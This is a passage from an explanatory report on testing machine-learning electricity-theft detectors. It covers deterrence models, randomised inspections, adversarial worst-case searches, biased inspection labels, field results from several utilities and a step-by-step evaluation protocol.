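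Those experiments concern malware that changes over time. If a program decides when to retrain, an attacker can try to influence that program too. A thief might change readings slowly enough to prevent retraining, or abruptly enough to trigger it while the false data are in the records. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied drift detectors and malware classifiers together and found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors. A utility's replay therefore has to include both its theft detector and the program that triggers retraining, because a result for one may not hold for the other.

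### When theft pays

So far the attacker always steals, but real customers can also decide that theft isn't worth the risk. Amin, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Electricity Theft Detection in Smart Utility Networks*, model this decision as part of a game in which the utility moves first. It sets its price, fines and investment in monitoring, and a larger investment raises the chance of detection. Customers then respond, and the fraudulent ones weigh the gain from theft against the chance and size of the fine.

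An earlier version of the model, Amin, Schwartz and Tembine, in *Incentives and Security in Electricity Distribution Networks*, gives the customer's payoff as

payoff = value of (b + s) − T(b) − ρ × F(s)

Here b is the electricity the customer pays for, s is the electricity stolen, T(b) is the bill, ρ is the chance of detection and F(s) is the fine. If the customer steals one more kWh instead of buying it, total consumption stays the same. The bill falls by the price of that kWh and the expected fine rises. With a constant price p and a fine of f per stolen kWh, theft doesn't pay when

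ρ × f ≥ p

If electricity costs 20 cents per kWh and the fine is $1 per stolen kWh, the utility has to detect at least 20% of thefts to deter stealing. If it only bills thieves for what they took, f equals p, and the threat of being billed deters only people who are certain they will be caught.

Many real penalties don't grow with each kWh, and tampering costs money. Let G be a year's gain from theft, k the cost of tampering and A a fixed penalty on top of the repayment. Theft doesn't pay when G ≤ k + ρ(G + A), which gives

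ρ ≥ (G − k) / (G + A)

Suppose the baker could save about $2,000 a year by halving the meter's readings. If tampering costs $300 and the penalty is $3,000, the chance of detection has to be at least 1,700 / 5,000, or 34%, to remove the expected gain.

That chance depends on inspections as well as the detector's recall. If the detector flags 60% of such thefts, crews visit 90% of flagged customers and technicians find the tampering in 80% of visits, then ρ is 43% and the theft doesn't pay. If crews can visit only half of the flagged customers, ρ falls to 24% and the theft becomes profitable. Hiring another crew might then deter more theft than improving the detector.

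The calculation assumes that customers know ρ and care only about money. Someone who believes the utility never checks won't be deterred by a true ρ of 43%, while a business owner who fears a criminal record may be deterred by a much lower one. The model also makes ρ depend on the utility's investment but not on how the customer steals. With a real detector, a thief can choose readings that raise no alarm. If inspectors visit only flagged customers, ρ is then zero for that thief, and no fine is large enough to deter them. Fines therefore can't prevent the worst-case undetected loss.

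### Thefts that nobody attempts

Recall covers only thefts that take place, so it leaves out any that a detector prevents. In an invented example, a utility has 100,000 customers, 1,000 of whom would each steal $500 a year without a detector. After the utility publicises its new detector, 700 of the 1,000 decide not to steal. The detector catches 120 of the other 300, a recall of 40%, and the utility recovers what those 120 stole.

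| | No detector | Publicised detector, 40% recall | Secret detector, 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who steal | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Thieves caught | 0 | 120 | 600 |
| Money recovered | $0 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Theft prevented | $0 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Remaining loss | $500,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 |

The secret detector has the better recall and recovers five times as much money, but leaves the utility with more than twice the loss. In general,

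value of a detector = loss without it − loss with it = theft prevented + money recovered

before subtracting the cost of inspections and false alarms.

Deterrence also lowers the hit rate. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the publicised detector would have a hit rate of 17% if all 1,000 thieves were still active, but with 300 left the hit rate is 6%. A manager who saw only that decline might shut down a detector that had removed most of the theft.

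Amin (2017), in *Network interdiction and inspection models for cyber-physical security*, describes an inspection game in which the utility weighs the gains from investigation and deterrence against the costs of investigations and false alarms. The utility doesn't know which customers are fraudulent or whether the general level of theft is high or low. Amin defines the value of a detector as the money gained by tuning it to these conditions, compared with leaving it at a fixed setting or having none. The best operating point can therefore change as thieves give up, even if the model stays the same.

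Amin and colleagues show that a utility under a price cap can have reason to invest less in catching theft than a fully informed regulator would choose, and they suggest that regulators set explicit targets for losses. In Brazil, consumers paid most of the cost of non-technical losses in 2024, so much of the benefit of deterring theft could go to them rather than the utility.

### Keeping the attacker guessing

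A random inspection can reach a customer whose readings never raise an alarm. If the utility spreads 90 random visits a month over 100,000 customers, each thief has about a 1% chance of a visit in a year, which hardly matters to the baker. If it instead picks at random from the 2,000 businesses with the most to gain from theft, each has a 42% chance. Provided technicians always find the tampering, that is above the 34% needed to deter the baker, regardless of the meter readings. Random visits are also useful for measurement, but they leave crews with 1,080 fewer visits a year for flagged customers.

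The same reasoning applies to where a utility puts its sensors. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017), which uses a city's gas pipelines as its example, notes that inspection systems typically don't account for strategic attackers. If a utility always puts its two portable sensors in the same places, an attacker can go elsewhere. Amin gives a bound for random placement. If covering the whole network takes n sensors and the defender has only b, the expected detection rate in equilibrium is at least b/n, provided the attacker's resources are also limited. In one of Amin's examples, seven sensors could cover a water network with 168 pipes, so two would detect 2/7 of the attacks, or 29%, even if the attacker knows how the defender chooses the locations.

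A random threshold makes it riskier for a thief to report usage just above the limit. Suppose a bakery always uses 25 kWh on Sundays, when it is closed, and any reading below the threshold raises an alarm. A fixed threshold of 24 kWh raises no false alarms but lets the baker hide 36 kWh on a 60 kWh day. A fixed threshold of 30 kWh cuts the hidden amount to 30 kWh but raises a false alarm every Sunday, or 52 a year. If the utility draws a new threshold between 18 and 30 kWh each day, a baker who wants no alarms still has to report 30 kWh, but false alarms fall to about 22 a year. A bolder baker could report 27 kWh to hide an extra 3 kWh a day, but would have an 82% chance of at least one alarm in a six-day week. The random threshold helps only if alarms lead to visits, because the baker has no reason to stay above it once crews get used to ignoring the bakery's alarms.

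Changing the detector works in a similar way. Zografopoulos and colleagues include this kind of approach, called moving target defence, among the protections for energy networks. The totals detector lets an informed baker hide 36 kWh a day, and the shape detector lets the same baker hide more than 59. If the utility picks one of the two at random each day, a baker who reports almost nothing in an ordinary pattern gets through half the time and hides about 30 kWh a day on average, even with no fine. The baker does better by reporting 24 kWh in an ordinary pattern, which passes both detectors and hides 36. Switching therefore keeps the worst case at 36 kWh a day, the same as with the totals detector alone, but raises recall against the six usual formulas from 17% to 50% without adding a second detector's false alarms.

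Testers can easily overrate these defences by giving the attacker too little information. For example, if an attack prepared for Monday's detector fails against Tuesday's, this shows only that the detector has changed. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) uses a fairer model of network intrusion, in which attacker and defender choose at the same time and the defender's false alarms count. In a test of a theft detector, the simulated attacker should know every detector in use, the range of thresholds and the probability of each choice, and should see the results of past inspections. Only the next random choice should stay secret. The attacker then looks for the readings that earn the most on average over many of the defender's possible choices.

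In a second run, testers should reveal the random choices to the attacker in advance, in case someone at the utility leaks them or the schedule is predictable. In the example with two detectors, the baker would then take 36 kWh on days with the totals detector and more than 59 on the others, or about 48 kWh a day on average. Keeping the choices secret therefore reduces the theft by about 12 kWh a day, and without that secrecy the utility would do better to run the totals detector every day.

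## What field inspections can and cannot show

The tests described so far use archived readings, simulated thieves or both. An inspection sends a technician to a real meter, so it can find thefts that no researcher thought of simulating. But a utility learns only about the addresses its crews visit, which are usually the ones the detector flagged.

### The West Java campaign

Haramaini and colleagues believe their West Java study is the largest field test of machine learning against electricity theft on a network without smart meters. Their detector uses logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to combine the scores of two ensembles of decision trees. They trained it on a random 70% of 2.36 million customers and tested it on the other 30%, where it had a recall of 94.5% and a precision of 79.3%. Because the split was random, the test didn't cover a later period than the training data.

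The researchers then scored all 2.36 million customers and gave the utility's field teams the 12,407 with the highest scores. The teams confirmed theft by 8,933 of them, or 72.0%. This is a hit rate, the share of inspections that found theft, although the study calls it a "detection rate", which could be mistaken for recall, the share of all thieves who were caught. The campaign's recall was far lower. The test set contained 29,387 customers labelled as thieves, which implies about 98,000 in the full data. The 8,933 cases equal about 9% of that number, and counting thieves nobody has caught would lower the share further. Recall was bound to be low because crews visited only one customer in 190.

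The 15.3% hit rate under the utility's old rules comes from earlier campaigns that Haramaini and colleagues describe as comparable, without saying when or where they took place or how many visits they involved. Nobody assigned customers or areas to the two systems at random. If inspectors in the earlier campaigns went further down their lists of suspects, that alone would have lowered the hit rate. Such differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 15% and 72%, but the "4.7-fold improvement" does not cleanly measure what the model added.

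A bigger problem with the inspection list is that crews may have revisited known thieves. The detector scored both new customers and those it had trained on, and a model tends to give high scores to people labeled as thieves in its training data. Haramaini and colleagues don't mention removing these people from the list. The study also describes the 12,407 inspections as its source of labels. They can't be the only source, since 12,407 inspections could not have identified 98,000 thieves, but if any of them supplied training labels, the field test was not independent. Reporting a separate hit rate for customers who had never been inspected before would resolve this.

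The result also comes from the model's first inspection campaign, before thieves had any reason to adapt to it, so it is a poor guide to how well the model will detect theft in the second year.

### Deep learning and other deployments

Field results for deep networks are scarce. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) describes a recurrent network that uses six months of a customer's consumption, together with the temperature and the unexplained losses on the customer's transformer. On data from after its training period, the network had a recall of 34.2% and a precision of 22.5%. Without the transformer losses as an input, recall fell to 22.3%.

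In August 2019 the network flagged 20 customers in Hangzhou for State Grid to inspect. Inspectors caught three of them stealing electricity, a hit rate of 15%. With so few visits, the long-run rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 38%. The researchers compare the 15% with zero, because State Grid's earlier models caught no thieves in the whole province in 2018, but that was a different year and a much larger area.

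Staff also strongly suspected six of the other 17 customers but found no clear evidence. The researchers think these six stole in June or July and restored their meters before the visit. If so, the real hit rate was 45%, and training data based on the inspection results will label six thieves as honest. Otherwise, staff suspected six honest customers because a model had flagged them. The inspection can't show which explanation is right, because a technician sees only the state of the meter on the day of the visit.

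The Spanish utility Endesa uses deep learning along with other machine learning on a much larger scale. It announced that it found theft in one of every two inspections, twice the rate of 2017. Smartgridsinfo (2021) dates that result to 2020 and reports more than 600,000 inspections from 2018 to 2020. For 2024, however, Parshall calculates a hit rate of about 17%, from 428,000 inspections and 71,000 cases. Inspections that followed citizens' tip-offs had a slightly higher rate, about 20%.

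More inspections usually lower the hit rate, but they shouldn't reduce the number of thefts found. If half of the roughly 200,000 inspections in 2020 had found theft, Endesa would have had about 100,000 cases that year. That is well above the 71,000 in 2024, a year for which Endesa (2025) reports a 33% increase. The "one in two" figure therefore probably covers only some of the inspections, perhaps those the AI selected.

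Hit rates from other utilities are just as hard to compare. According to Parshall, CenterPoint in Texas confirms a case in 50% to 60% of field visits, while Greece's distribution operator found at least 200 thefts in 1,155 checks of large consumers in tourist areas, or about 17%. A supplier of analytics software to BC Hydro claimed that more than 80% of the leads acted on were correct, but it counted errors in the company's own data as successes.

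Some of the largest thefts may involve power that never passes through a meter. IANS's *Adani Electricity cuts AT&C losses with crackdown on power theft* (2026) reports that the Mumbai utility made 36,720 mass raids in 2025–26 and booked 5,897 theft cases. The ratio of cases to raids, 16%, isn't a hit rate, since a raid may cover many premises. The three major cases that the company names all involved direct supply to moulding workshops and made up about 7% of the value of all the theft it assessed. Adani chose which cases to name, so they don't establish how common direct supply is, but its crews also recovered 79 tons of illegal wire. Like the bakery oven that was on an illegal connection from the start, a workshop that had always drawn its power this way might leave no trace in customers' readings.

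### Thieves whom nobody inspects

*Theft Analysis 2019/20* (2018), a British gas industry paper, set out to divide unexplained gas among classes of customer. It points out that theft "will only be detected where it is looked for", so records of detected theft, the obvious guide for the division, also reflected where people had looked.

When a utility uses a detector to choose whom to inspect, a thief who avoids being flagged usually gets no visit, and the utility may count that customer as honest. A utility can have a hit rate of 90%, or the 95% accuracy reported for UFD's system, and still miss most of the theft. Before it had smart meters, BC Hydro recorded 430 to 594 theft cases a year. Parshall roughly estimates, from police seizure files, that this was perhaps a tenth of the cannabis growers who were stealing power.

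Estimates of this kind need a figure for total theft, which utilities seldom have. Retail Energy Code, which manages the rules for Britain's energy suppliers, says the country went about ten years without a reliable estimate of energy theft, and in 2021 it commissioned a method for producing one. British suppliers confirmed 16,581 thefts in 2022/23, but without a total nobody can say what share of all thefts that was.

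Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, measured how unrepresentative inspected customers can be. Their Brazilian data covered 3.6 million customers, of whom about 620,000 had received at least one inspection and about 3 million had received none. They trained a decision tree to guess from a customer's details whether an inspector had ever visited. If the utility had chosen customers at random, the tree would have done no better than chance. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

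MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the inspected and uninspected customers the tree classifies correctly. FP counts uninspected customers it classifies as inspected, and FN counts the reverse. Guessing scores about 0, and a perfect tree scores 1. Location alone gave 0.22, customer class (such as residential or commercial) gave 0.16, and all six details together gave 0.27. Past inspections had concentrated on certain neighbourhoods and kinds of customer. The six details did not include consumption, which often prompts an inspection, so the full bias is probably larger.

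### Correcting the labels

One remedy is to give each inspected customer a weight during training:

weight = share of all customers inspected / share of similar customers inspected

In the Brazilian data, about 17% of customers had been inspected. A customer from a neighbourhood where the share was 34% would get a weight of 0.5, and one from a neighbourhood where it was 1.7% would get 10.

Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, corrected for biases in data on 150,700 customers. Their detector's AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.644 when they corrected for the scarcity of fraud, to 0.714 when they also corrected for location, and to 0.740 when they added customer class. But they tested the detector only on customers the utility had inspected, and left creating an unbiased test set to future work. The higher AUC therefore doesn't show that the detector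 works better on uninspected customers.

The earlier survey by Glauner and colleagues notes that the weights work only if every kind of customer has some chance of being inspected. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. The correction also requires that, among customers who look alike in the data, thieves are no more likely to be inspected than honest customers. Tip-offs violate this condition because neighbours report people for reasons that aren't in the data.

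Researchers can also leave uninspected customers unlabelled instead of treating them as honest. *Non-technical Loss Detection with Statistical Profile Images Based on Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) used 193 inspected customers, 54 of whom had irregularities, and another 2,929 without labels, whose readings the network could still learn from. But the researchers again had only inspected customers for validation, and a group in which 28% have irregularities is unlikely to resemble the other 2,929.

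A related method, positive-unlabelled learning, uses only confirmed cases and unlabelled ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which applies it to finding illicit massage businesses, explains that the standard version assumes the confirmed cases are a random draw from all real cases. If c is the share of thieves who have been caught, then for a customer with data x

chance of stealing given x = chance of being a caught thief given x / c

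Suppose the utility has caught 20% of thieves, and a model estimates that 5% of customers with a certain pattern of readings are caught thieves. The formula implies that 25% of the customers with that pattern steal.

Thieves who adapt break the assumption. For example, they might choose a pattern of readings that looks ordinary. If half the customers with that pattern steal but the utility has caught only 1% of those thieves, caught thieves make up 0.5% of the group. Dividing by the overall catch rate of 20% gives an estimate of 2.5%, so the method would rate the group as fairly safe even though half of its customers steal. No calculation on existing labels can reveal this error, because hardly any of the labels come from such thieves.

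### Estimating recall from random visits

To find out what its detector misses, a utility has to inspect a random sample of the customers the detector didn't flag. In a hypothetical example, a utility with 100,000 customers inspects all 500 that its detector flags, plus 1,000 chosen at random from the rest.

| | Customers | Inspected | Frauds found | Estimated thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 350 | 350 |
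| Not flagged | 99,500 | 1,000 | 10 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 360 | 1,345 |

The random visits found fraud at 1% of addresses, which implies 995 thieves among the 99,500 unflagged customers. So

recall = 350 / (350 + 995) = 26%

The detector's hit rate is 70%, but it misses about three quarters of the thieves. If the utility counted only the frauds it found, it would calculate a recall of 350 out of 360, or 97%.

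The estimate is imprecise because it depends on just ten frauds. The true rate among unflagged customers could plausibly be from 0.48% to 1.83% (a 95% confidence interval). That is about 480 to 1,820 thieves, which puts recall between 16% and 42%. With 4,000 random visits and 40 frauds, the range for recall would narrow to between 21% and 33%. Finding no fraud in 1,000 visits wouldn't prove that the detector catches nearly everyone. The true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 300 missed thieves and a recall of 54%.

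These ranges assume that technicians find all the fraud. If they find 80% in both groups, the estimated recall stays at 26%, because the error cancels out. But unflagged thieves may also be better at hiding the evidence. If technicians find 80% of the fraud among flagged customers and only 50% among the others, there are about 440 flagged thieves and 1,990 unflagged ones, and recall is 18%. Repeat visits may not help much because, as Parshall notes, a computing site well hidden from one inspector is likely to be well hidden from the next.

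Crews should also estimate how much each thief took. If the 350 flagged thieves stole 2,000 kWh a year each and the 995 it missed stole 6,000 each, the detector would have caught 26% of the thieves but only about 10% of the stolen energy. The utility can send more of the random visits to large customers, as long as it knows each customer's chance of selection and weights the results to match. It should also draw the sample from addresses rather than its customer list, which may not include a workshop with an illegal direct supply.

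A utility can also test its detector against thefts discovered by other means, which costs almost nothing because the records already exist. Tip-offs to Endesa led to more than 3,500 cases in 2024. If its detector had flagged 1,400 of those customers before the tips arrived, its recall for this kind of theft would be about 40%. This check can't replace a random sample, because tip-offs favour thefts that neighbours can see.

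### Trials that would reveal adaptation

A single estimate of recall can't show whether thieves are responding to the detector, so a utility has to keep measuring after launch. The monthly hit rate is the easiest thing to track, but it can also fall because crews catch the most obvious thieves first or because publicity deters others. The season matters too, since most of the thieves in the Hangzhou researchers' data were caught in December, January, July and August. A utility should therefore compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

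Counts of detected thefts are even harder to interpret. Parshall reports that Malaysia's national utility detected 379 thefts through smart meters in 2021 and 1,900 in 2025. The number of smart meters may have grown just as fast, and nobody has published how many inspections were done in those years.

Inspecting a few randomly chosen unflagged customers every month helps to distinguish between the explanations. The table assumes that the utility flags the same number of customers each month.

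| Hit rate among flagged customers | Fraud rate in the random sample | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | People are stealing less |
| Falls | Stays level | Crews have caught the obvious thieves |
| Falls | Rises | Thieves have learned to avoid being flagged |

Detecting such changes requires a large random sample. If fraud among unflagged customers doubled from 1% to 2%, the utility would need about 2,300 random visits before the change and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The reports on the deployments described here don't mention ongoing random inspections. Parshall calculated how many random inspections a search for hidden computing sites would need, but this was not a field trial.

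To learn whether a new detector is better than the old one, the utility can randomly assign each area to one of them and make the same number of visits per customer in every area. In West Java, the utility could have done this with its 93 administrative areas, averaging 133 of the 12,407 visits in each. Assigning whole areas works better than assigning individual customers because, as Glauner and colleagues suggest in their survey, neighbours probably tell each other about methods of theft and the results of inspections. The result is less precise, though, because customers in the same area tend to resemble each other, so the analysis has to compare 93 areas and can't treat the visits as 12,407 independent results.

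The trial should run for at least a year and include random visits in every area. If the new detector's lead shrinks while fraud among its unflagged customers rises, thieves are probably adapting to it. Balance meters would add a measure that doesn't depend on inspectors. The West Java and Hangzhou studies each compared a new model with results from earlier inspections rather than using random assignment.

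A utility can also simulate thefts of known size. With the customer's consent and any required regulatory approval, it installs a test meter that under-records by a set amount, next to an accurate meter used for billing. Neither the people running the detector nor the inspection crews know where the test meters are. If the detector flags 40 of 50 test meters, its recall for those settings is 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%. The utility could also test how much knowing the detector helps a thief avoid detection, by setting half of the meters to report a fixed fraction of consumption and having a tester who knows the detector choose the readings for the other half. The result would apply only to the kinds of theft the tester tries.

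None of the deployments described here includes such a test, and the Haitian microgrid study simulated theft only in the data. The closest field experiment that Parshall describes took place in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where the electricity company cut off the internet in two villages without warning. Demand fell by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 cryptocurrency mining machines use. The cutoff revealed a hidden load whose size the company had not known beforehand. With authorised test meters, a utility would know the size of each theft in advance and could count the ones its detector missed.

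## A step-by-step evaluation protocol for a utility fraud detector

The eleven steps below combine the tests described so far into a sequence in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. The sequence is not an adopted standard. No regulator requires the steps as a set, and none of the deployments described earlier is known to have gone through them all.

Most of the work is split between the builders, who make the detector and may work for a vendor, and an attack team, which tries to get simulated theft past it. The attack team's members should not help build the detector, and their pay should not depend on whether it passes, because people who test their own defence can easily stop once an attack fails. Most of the published evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues checked had relied on weak attacks. The attack team still needs everything the builders have, including the code,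 training data and thresholds. If a vendor refuses to share these, the utility can test only against attackers who lack full knowledge, and should state this when it reports the results.

| Step | Input | Output | Who | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the inspection capacity | Crew schedules, legal powers | A written purpose for the score and a number of visits | Head of inspections | Letting the score decide bills as well as visits |
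| 2. Freeze the whole system | Model, features, rules, exemptions, retraining schedule | One numbered version with a log | Builders | Freezing the network but not the rules around it |
| 3. Run a clean test in time order | Archived readings and inspection results | Scores for a later year | Analysts outside the building team | Including readings taken after an inspection |
| 4. Set the operating point | Scores from before the test year, visits available | A threshold, with recall and false alarms by group | Head of inspections, analysts | Choosing the threshold that looks best on the test year |
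| 5. Describe the attackers | Theft case files, tariffs, meter security | A signed description of each attacker | Attack team, field investigators | Weakening the attacker after a bad result |
| 6. Search for the worst undetected loss | Frozen system, attacker descriptions, honest readings | Loss at three levels of knowledge | Attack team | Reusing attacks designed for another detector |
| 7. Check the search | The search, copies of the detector with planted weaknesses | A pass, or a better search | A reviewer who didn't write the search | Taking a failed attack as proof of a strong detector |
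| 8. Replay retraining | A year of archived data with an attacker added | Cumulative loss with and without retraining | Attack team, builders | Retraining on perfect labels |
| 9. Run silently | Live readings | Lists that nobody acts on | IT and inspection staff | Judging the detector only on visits the old system chose |
| 10. Launch with random inspections | The chosen detector | Field hit rate and estimated recall | Head of inspections, outside analyst | Dropping the random visits when crews are busy |
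| 11. Repeat after set triggers | A list of triggers | New results for the steps affected | Internal audit | Treating a changed detector as the old version |

Some of these mistakes appear in published studies, and others are simply easy to make. Nobody has counted which are most common in utilities.

### From crew schedules to a threshold

A hypothetical utility has 100,000 meters and crews that can make 500 inspections a month. It reserves 100 inspections for customers chosen at random and uses the detector to choose the other 400, or 4,800 a year. In its written purpose for the detector, the utility states that a score can put a customer on the inspection list but can't lead to a bill, a penalty or a disconnection.

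The two candidates are detector A, a deep network that reads half-hourly data, and detector B, a simpler model that compares a customer's weekly totals with the customer's own history. Each works alongside the utility's old rule about falling consumption, so the frozen version of each includes that rule and the list of vacant homes exempt from it. The utility also logs every input and output, which may be unusual. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

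For the clean test, the builders train both detectors on data up to the end of 2024, and the analysts test them on data from 2025, when inspectors recorded 1,000 thefts. The analysts have to cut off each customer's readings at the inspection date, because recorded consumption jumps when a technician repairs a tampered meter, and a detector given those later readings can use the jump to identify the thief.

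The analysts set each threshold using data from the last months of 2024, so that it produces about 400 names a month. Some utilities may prefer to take the 400 highest scores each month, which always fills the list exactly but makes the effective threshold vary. When a heat wave or a long holiday makes many honest customers look unusual, the threshold rises, and a thief can score higher than usual and still stay off the list. The attack team should test this kind of list in the month when the effective threshold is highest.

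### Attacking both candidates

Field investigators and the attack team agree on a description of the attacker and sign it before the search begins. The attacker pays a flat 20 cents per kWh, can set any reading on their own meter but no one else's, and learns only whether an inspector comes. With accurate readings, the average customer in the test sample would pay $730 a year.

A thief who ignores the detector copies a theft from the utility's case files, where the average theft is worth $400 a year. The utility recovers the money from thieves it catches, so a detector with 62% recall leaves an average loss of $152 a year (38% of $400). For the two attackers who adapt, the team searches for the readings that save the attacker the most money without raising an alarm.

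The first search against detector B finds that a thief with full knowledge of the detector can take $190 a year, while a thief with only a substitute model can take $235. Full knowledge should allow at least as much theft, so the search must have missed something. A longer search from more varied starting points raises the full-knowledge figure to $275 and also finds 96% of the weaknesses that a reviewer plants in copies of the detector. If the utility had stopped at the first result, it would have understated the loss by almost a third.

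The attack team then replays 2025 with the detectors retrained each month. Thieves that a detector misses are recorded as honest customers. The loss rises to $540 for detector A and $290 for detector B.

### The silent run and the launch

During a silent run, the new detector scores live data for perhaps three months while crews keep working from the old list. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a similar progression, from dedicated test equipment to realistic non-production systems and only then to production.

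In the first silent month, detector A flags 1,100 customers instead of 400 because the meter supplier has changed how its meters report a missed reading, and the detector treats each gap as zero consumption. Tests on archived data could not have revealed this problem. The builders correct the input, and the analysts and the attack team have to rerun their tests on the new version. A silent run can't show whether thieves will adapt, though, because the new detector's flags don't lead to any visits.

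After launch, the utility uses the 100 random visits a month to estimate how much theft the detector misses. If 1% of unflagged customers steal, inspectors will find about one thief a month on these visits. A drop from two in March to none in April could easily be chance, so the utility should base its estimate on the yearly total of 1,200 visits.

Some changes require repeating only part of the protocol. A new tariff changes what a thief can gain, so the attack team has to redo steps 5 to 8. The utility should also repeat those steps if details of the detector leak, investigators find a new kind of tampering, or the fraud rate in the random sample rises. New meter software requires another silent run. When the utility replaces the model, it should repeat everything from step 2. Even if none of this happens, a yearly repeat is sensible because customers' consumption changes.

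### The results on one page

| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Recall on recorded thieves | 62% | 54% |
| Hit rate | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| False alarm rate over the year | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Loss per thief per year, ignoring the detector | $152 | $184 |
| Loss per thief per year, using a substitute | $395 | $235 |
| Loss per thief per year, full knowledge | $510 | $275 |
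| The same, with monthly retraining | $540 | $290 |
| Planted weaknesses found by the search | 97% | 96% |
| False alarm rate, low users | 6% | 5% |
| False alarm rate, empty homes | 12% | 15% |
| False alarm rate, new solar owners | 10% | 35% |
| False alarm rate, everyone else | 3.6% | 3.1% |

With the same number of visits, the old rule alone would let an informed thief take $584 a year. Detector A's network reduces that by only $44, while detector B reduces it by $294. Accuracy is nearly useless here, as it usually is when thieves are rare. The hit rates are probably too low, because some flagged customers whom nobody visited in 2025 may have been stealing.

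When two reasonable tests of the same quantity disagree, the evaluator should put the worse result in the table. Hoque and colleagues adopted this rule for their grid detectors, and it removes the temptation to choose a test based on its result.

### When to choose the less accurate detector

Detector A catches more of last year's thieves, but detector B limits the damage from thieves who adapt. If s is the share of thieves who adapt with full knowledge,

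average loss with A = 152 × (1 − s) + 540 × s

average loss with B = 184 × (1 − s) + 290 × s

The two detectors allow equal losses when s is about 0.11. Suppose investigators keep finding meters that were professionally altered in the same way, and the utility estimates that 30% of its 1,000 thieves use a method designed to evade its detector. Detector A would then allow losses of about $268,000 a year and detector B about $216,000. The utility should choose detector B, even though it has lower accuracy, recall and hit rate.

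Detector A, the more accurate one, becomes the better choice if nearly all the thefts are old bypasses that nobody has touched for years. With 5% of thieves adapting, detector A allows about $171,000 in theft and detector B about $189,000. If a later search found that an informed thief could take $520 a year under detector B instead of $290, detector B would be the better choice only if more than 60% of thieves adapted.

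Utilities rarely know s, but they can compare the costs of guessing wrong. If the utility picks detector B and nobody adapts, it loses $32,000 a year more than it needed to. If it picks detector A and everyone adapts, it loses an extra $250,000. This favours detector B when the utility has little idea how its thieves behave. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the second outcome may be very unlikely and the figures exclude the cost to honest customers.

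### Customers who did nothing wrong

The two detectors have almost the same overall false alarm rate, but under detector B an honest customer who has just installed solar panels is about 11 times as likely to get a visit as an ordinary customer. The panels cut the electricity the household takes from the grid, and the detector's input shows only that drop. Within a year, the detector would wrongly put 700 of the utility's 2,000 new solar owners on the inspection list. If it also caught ten solar owners who were stealing, 700 of the 710 visits to this group would go to honest households.

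Low users and empty homes can also trigger false alarms. When a household uses very little, switching off one old freezer causes a large percentage drop. A family that cuts back because it can't afford the bill can look like one that has started to steal. Utilities should report false alarms separately for such groups, and by neighbourhood if past inspections concentrated on certain areas. Small groups need several months of data, because a few alarms can double their rate.

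The utility can give detector B its register of solar installations, so that the model accounts for the fall. If this cut the group's false alarm rate from 35% to 5%, it would free 600 visits a year. But a thief could try to get onto the solar register, so someone has to verify each installation, and the attack team has to repeat its search with the register included.

Before a customer goes on the inspection list, a trained employee should look for an innocent explanation. At ten minutes each, reviewing 400 customers a month takes about 67 hours. The reviewer should look at the readings and the customer's circumstances and write down a judgement before seeing the detector's score, because it is easy to agree with a score you have already seen. If the reviewer never rules anyone out, the review has probably become a formality.

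The visit should be a meter check, not an accusation. A score is a reason to inspect a meter, and only what the technician finds there can be evidence of theft. Even physical evidence can wrongly implicate the current customer, since a previous tenant may have tampered with the meter or the meter may be faulty.

Technicians also make mistakes. Under detector B, about 4,260 of the 4,800 visits a year go to customers with no recorded theft. If technicians wrongly report tampering in 1% of those visits, the utility accuses about 43 honest customers. The other 540 visits go to real thieves, so about one accusation in 14 would be false.

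Customers need a practical way to contest a finding of fraud. The utility should give them the readings, the photographs and the calculation of the debt, let them have the meter tested independently, and assign the appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the case. It shouldn't disconnect them for the disputed debt while the appeal is open, unless the installation is dangerous. If the customer wins, the utility must also correct the label in its training data so that the next detector isn't trained on the wrong one.

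The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has the right to human intervention and to contest the result. A utility that used scores to issue penalties would be much more likely to fall under this restriction than one that used them only to send inspectors.

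### What official texts require

Official guidance supports many of these steps but doesn't prescribe the whole protocol. Hoque and colleagues note that existing standards certify grid devices against corrupted data and electromagnetic interference, but not against this kind of deliberate manipulation.

The most useful official text for the attacker descriptions in step 5 is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The current edition dates from March 2025, with a corrected file from April and a June note about a further error. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform later standards and practice guides, so it provides common terms for describing attacks but no pass mark, such as a limit on how much theft can go undetected.

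The EU AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions. Article 9 requires testing before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance.

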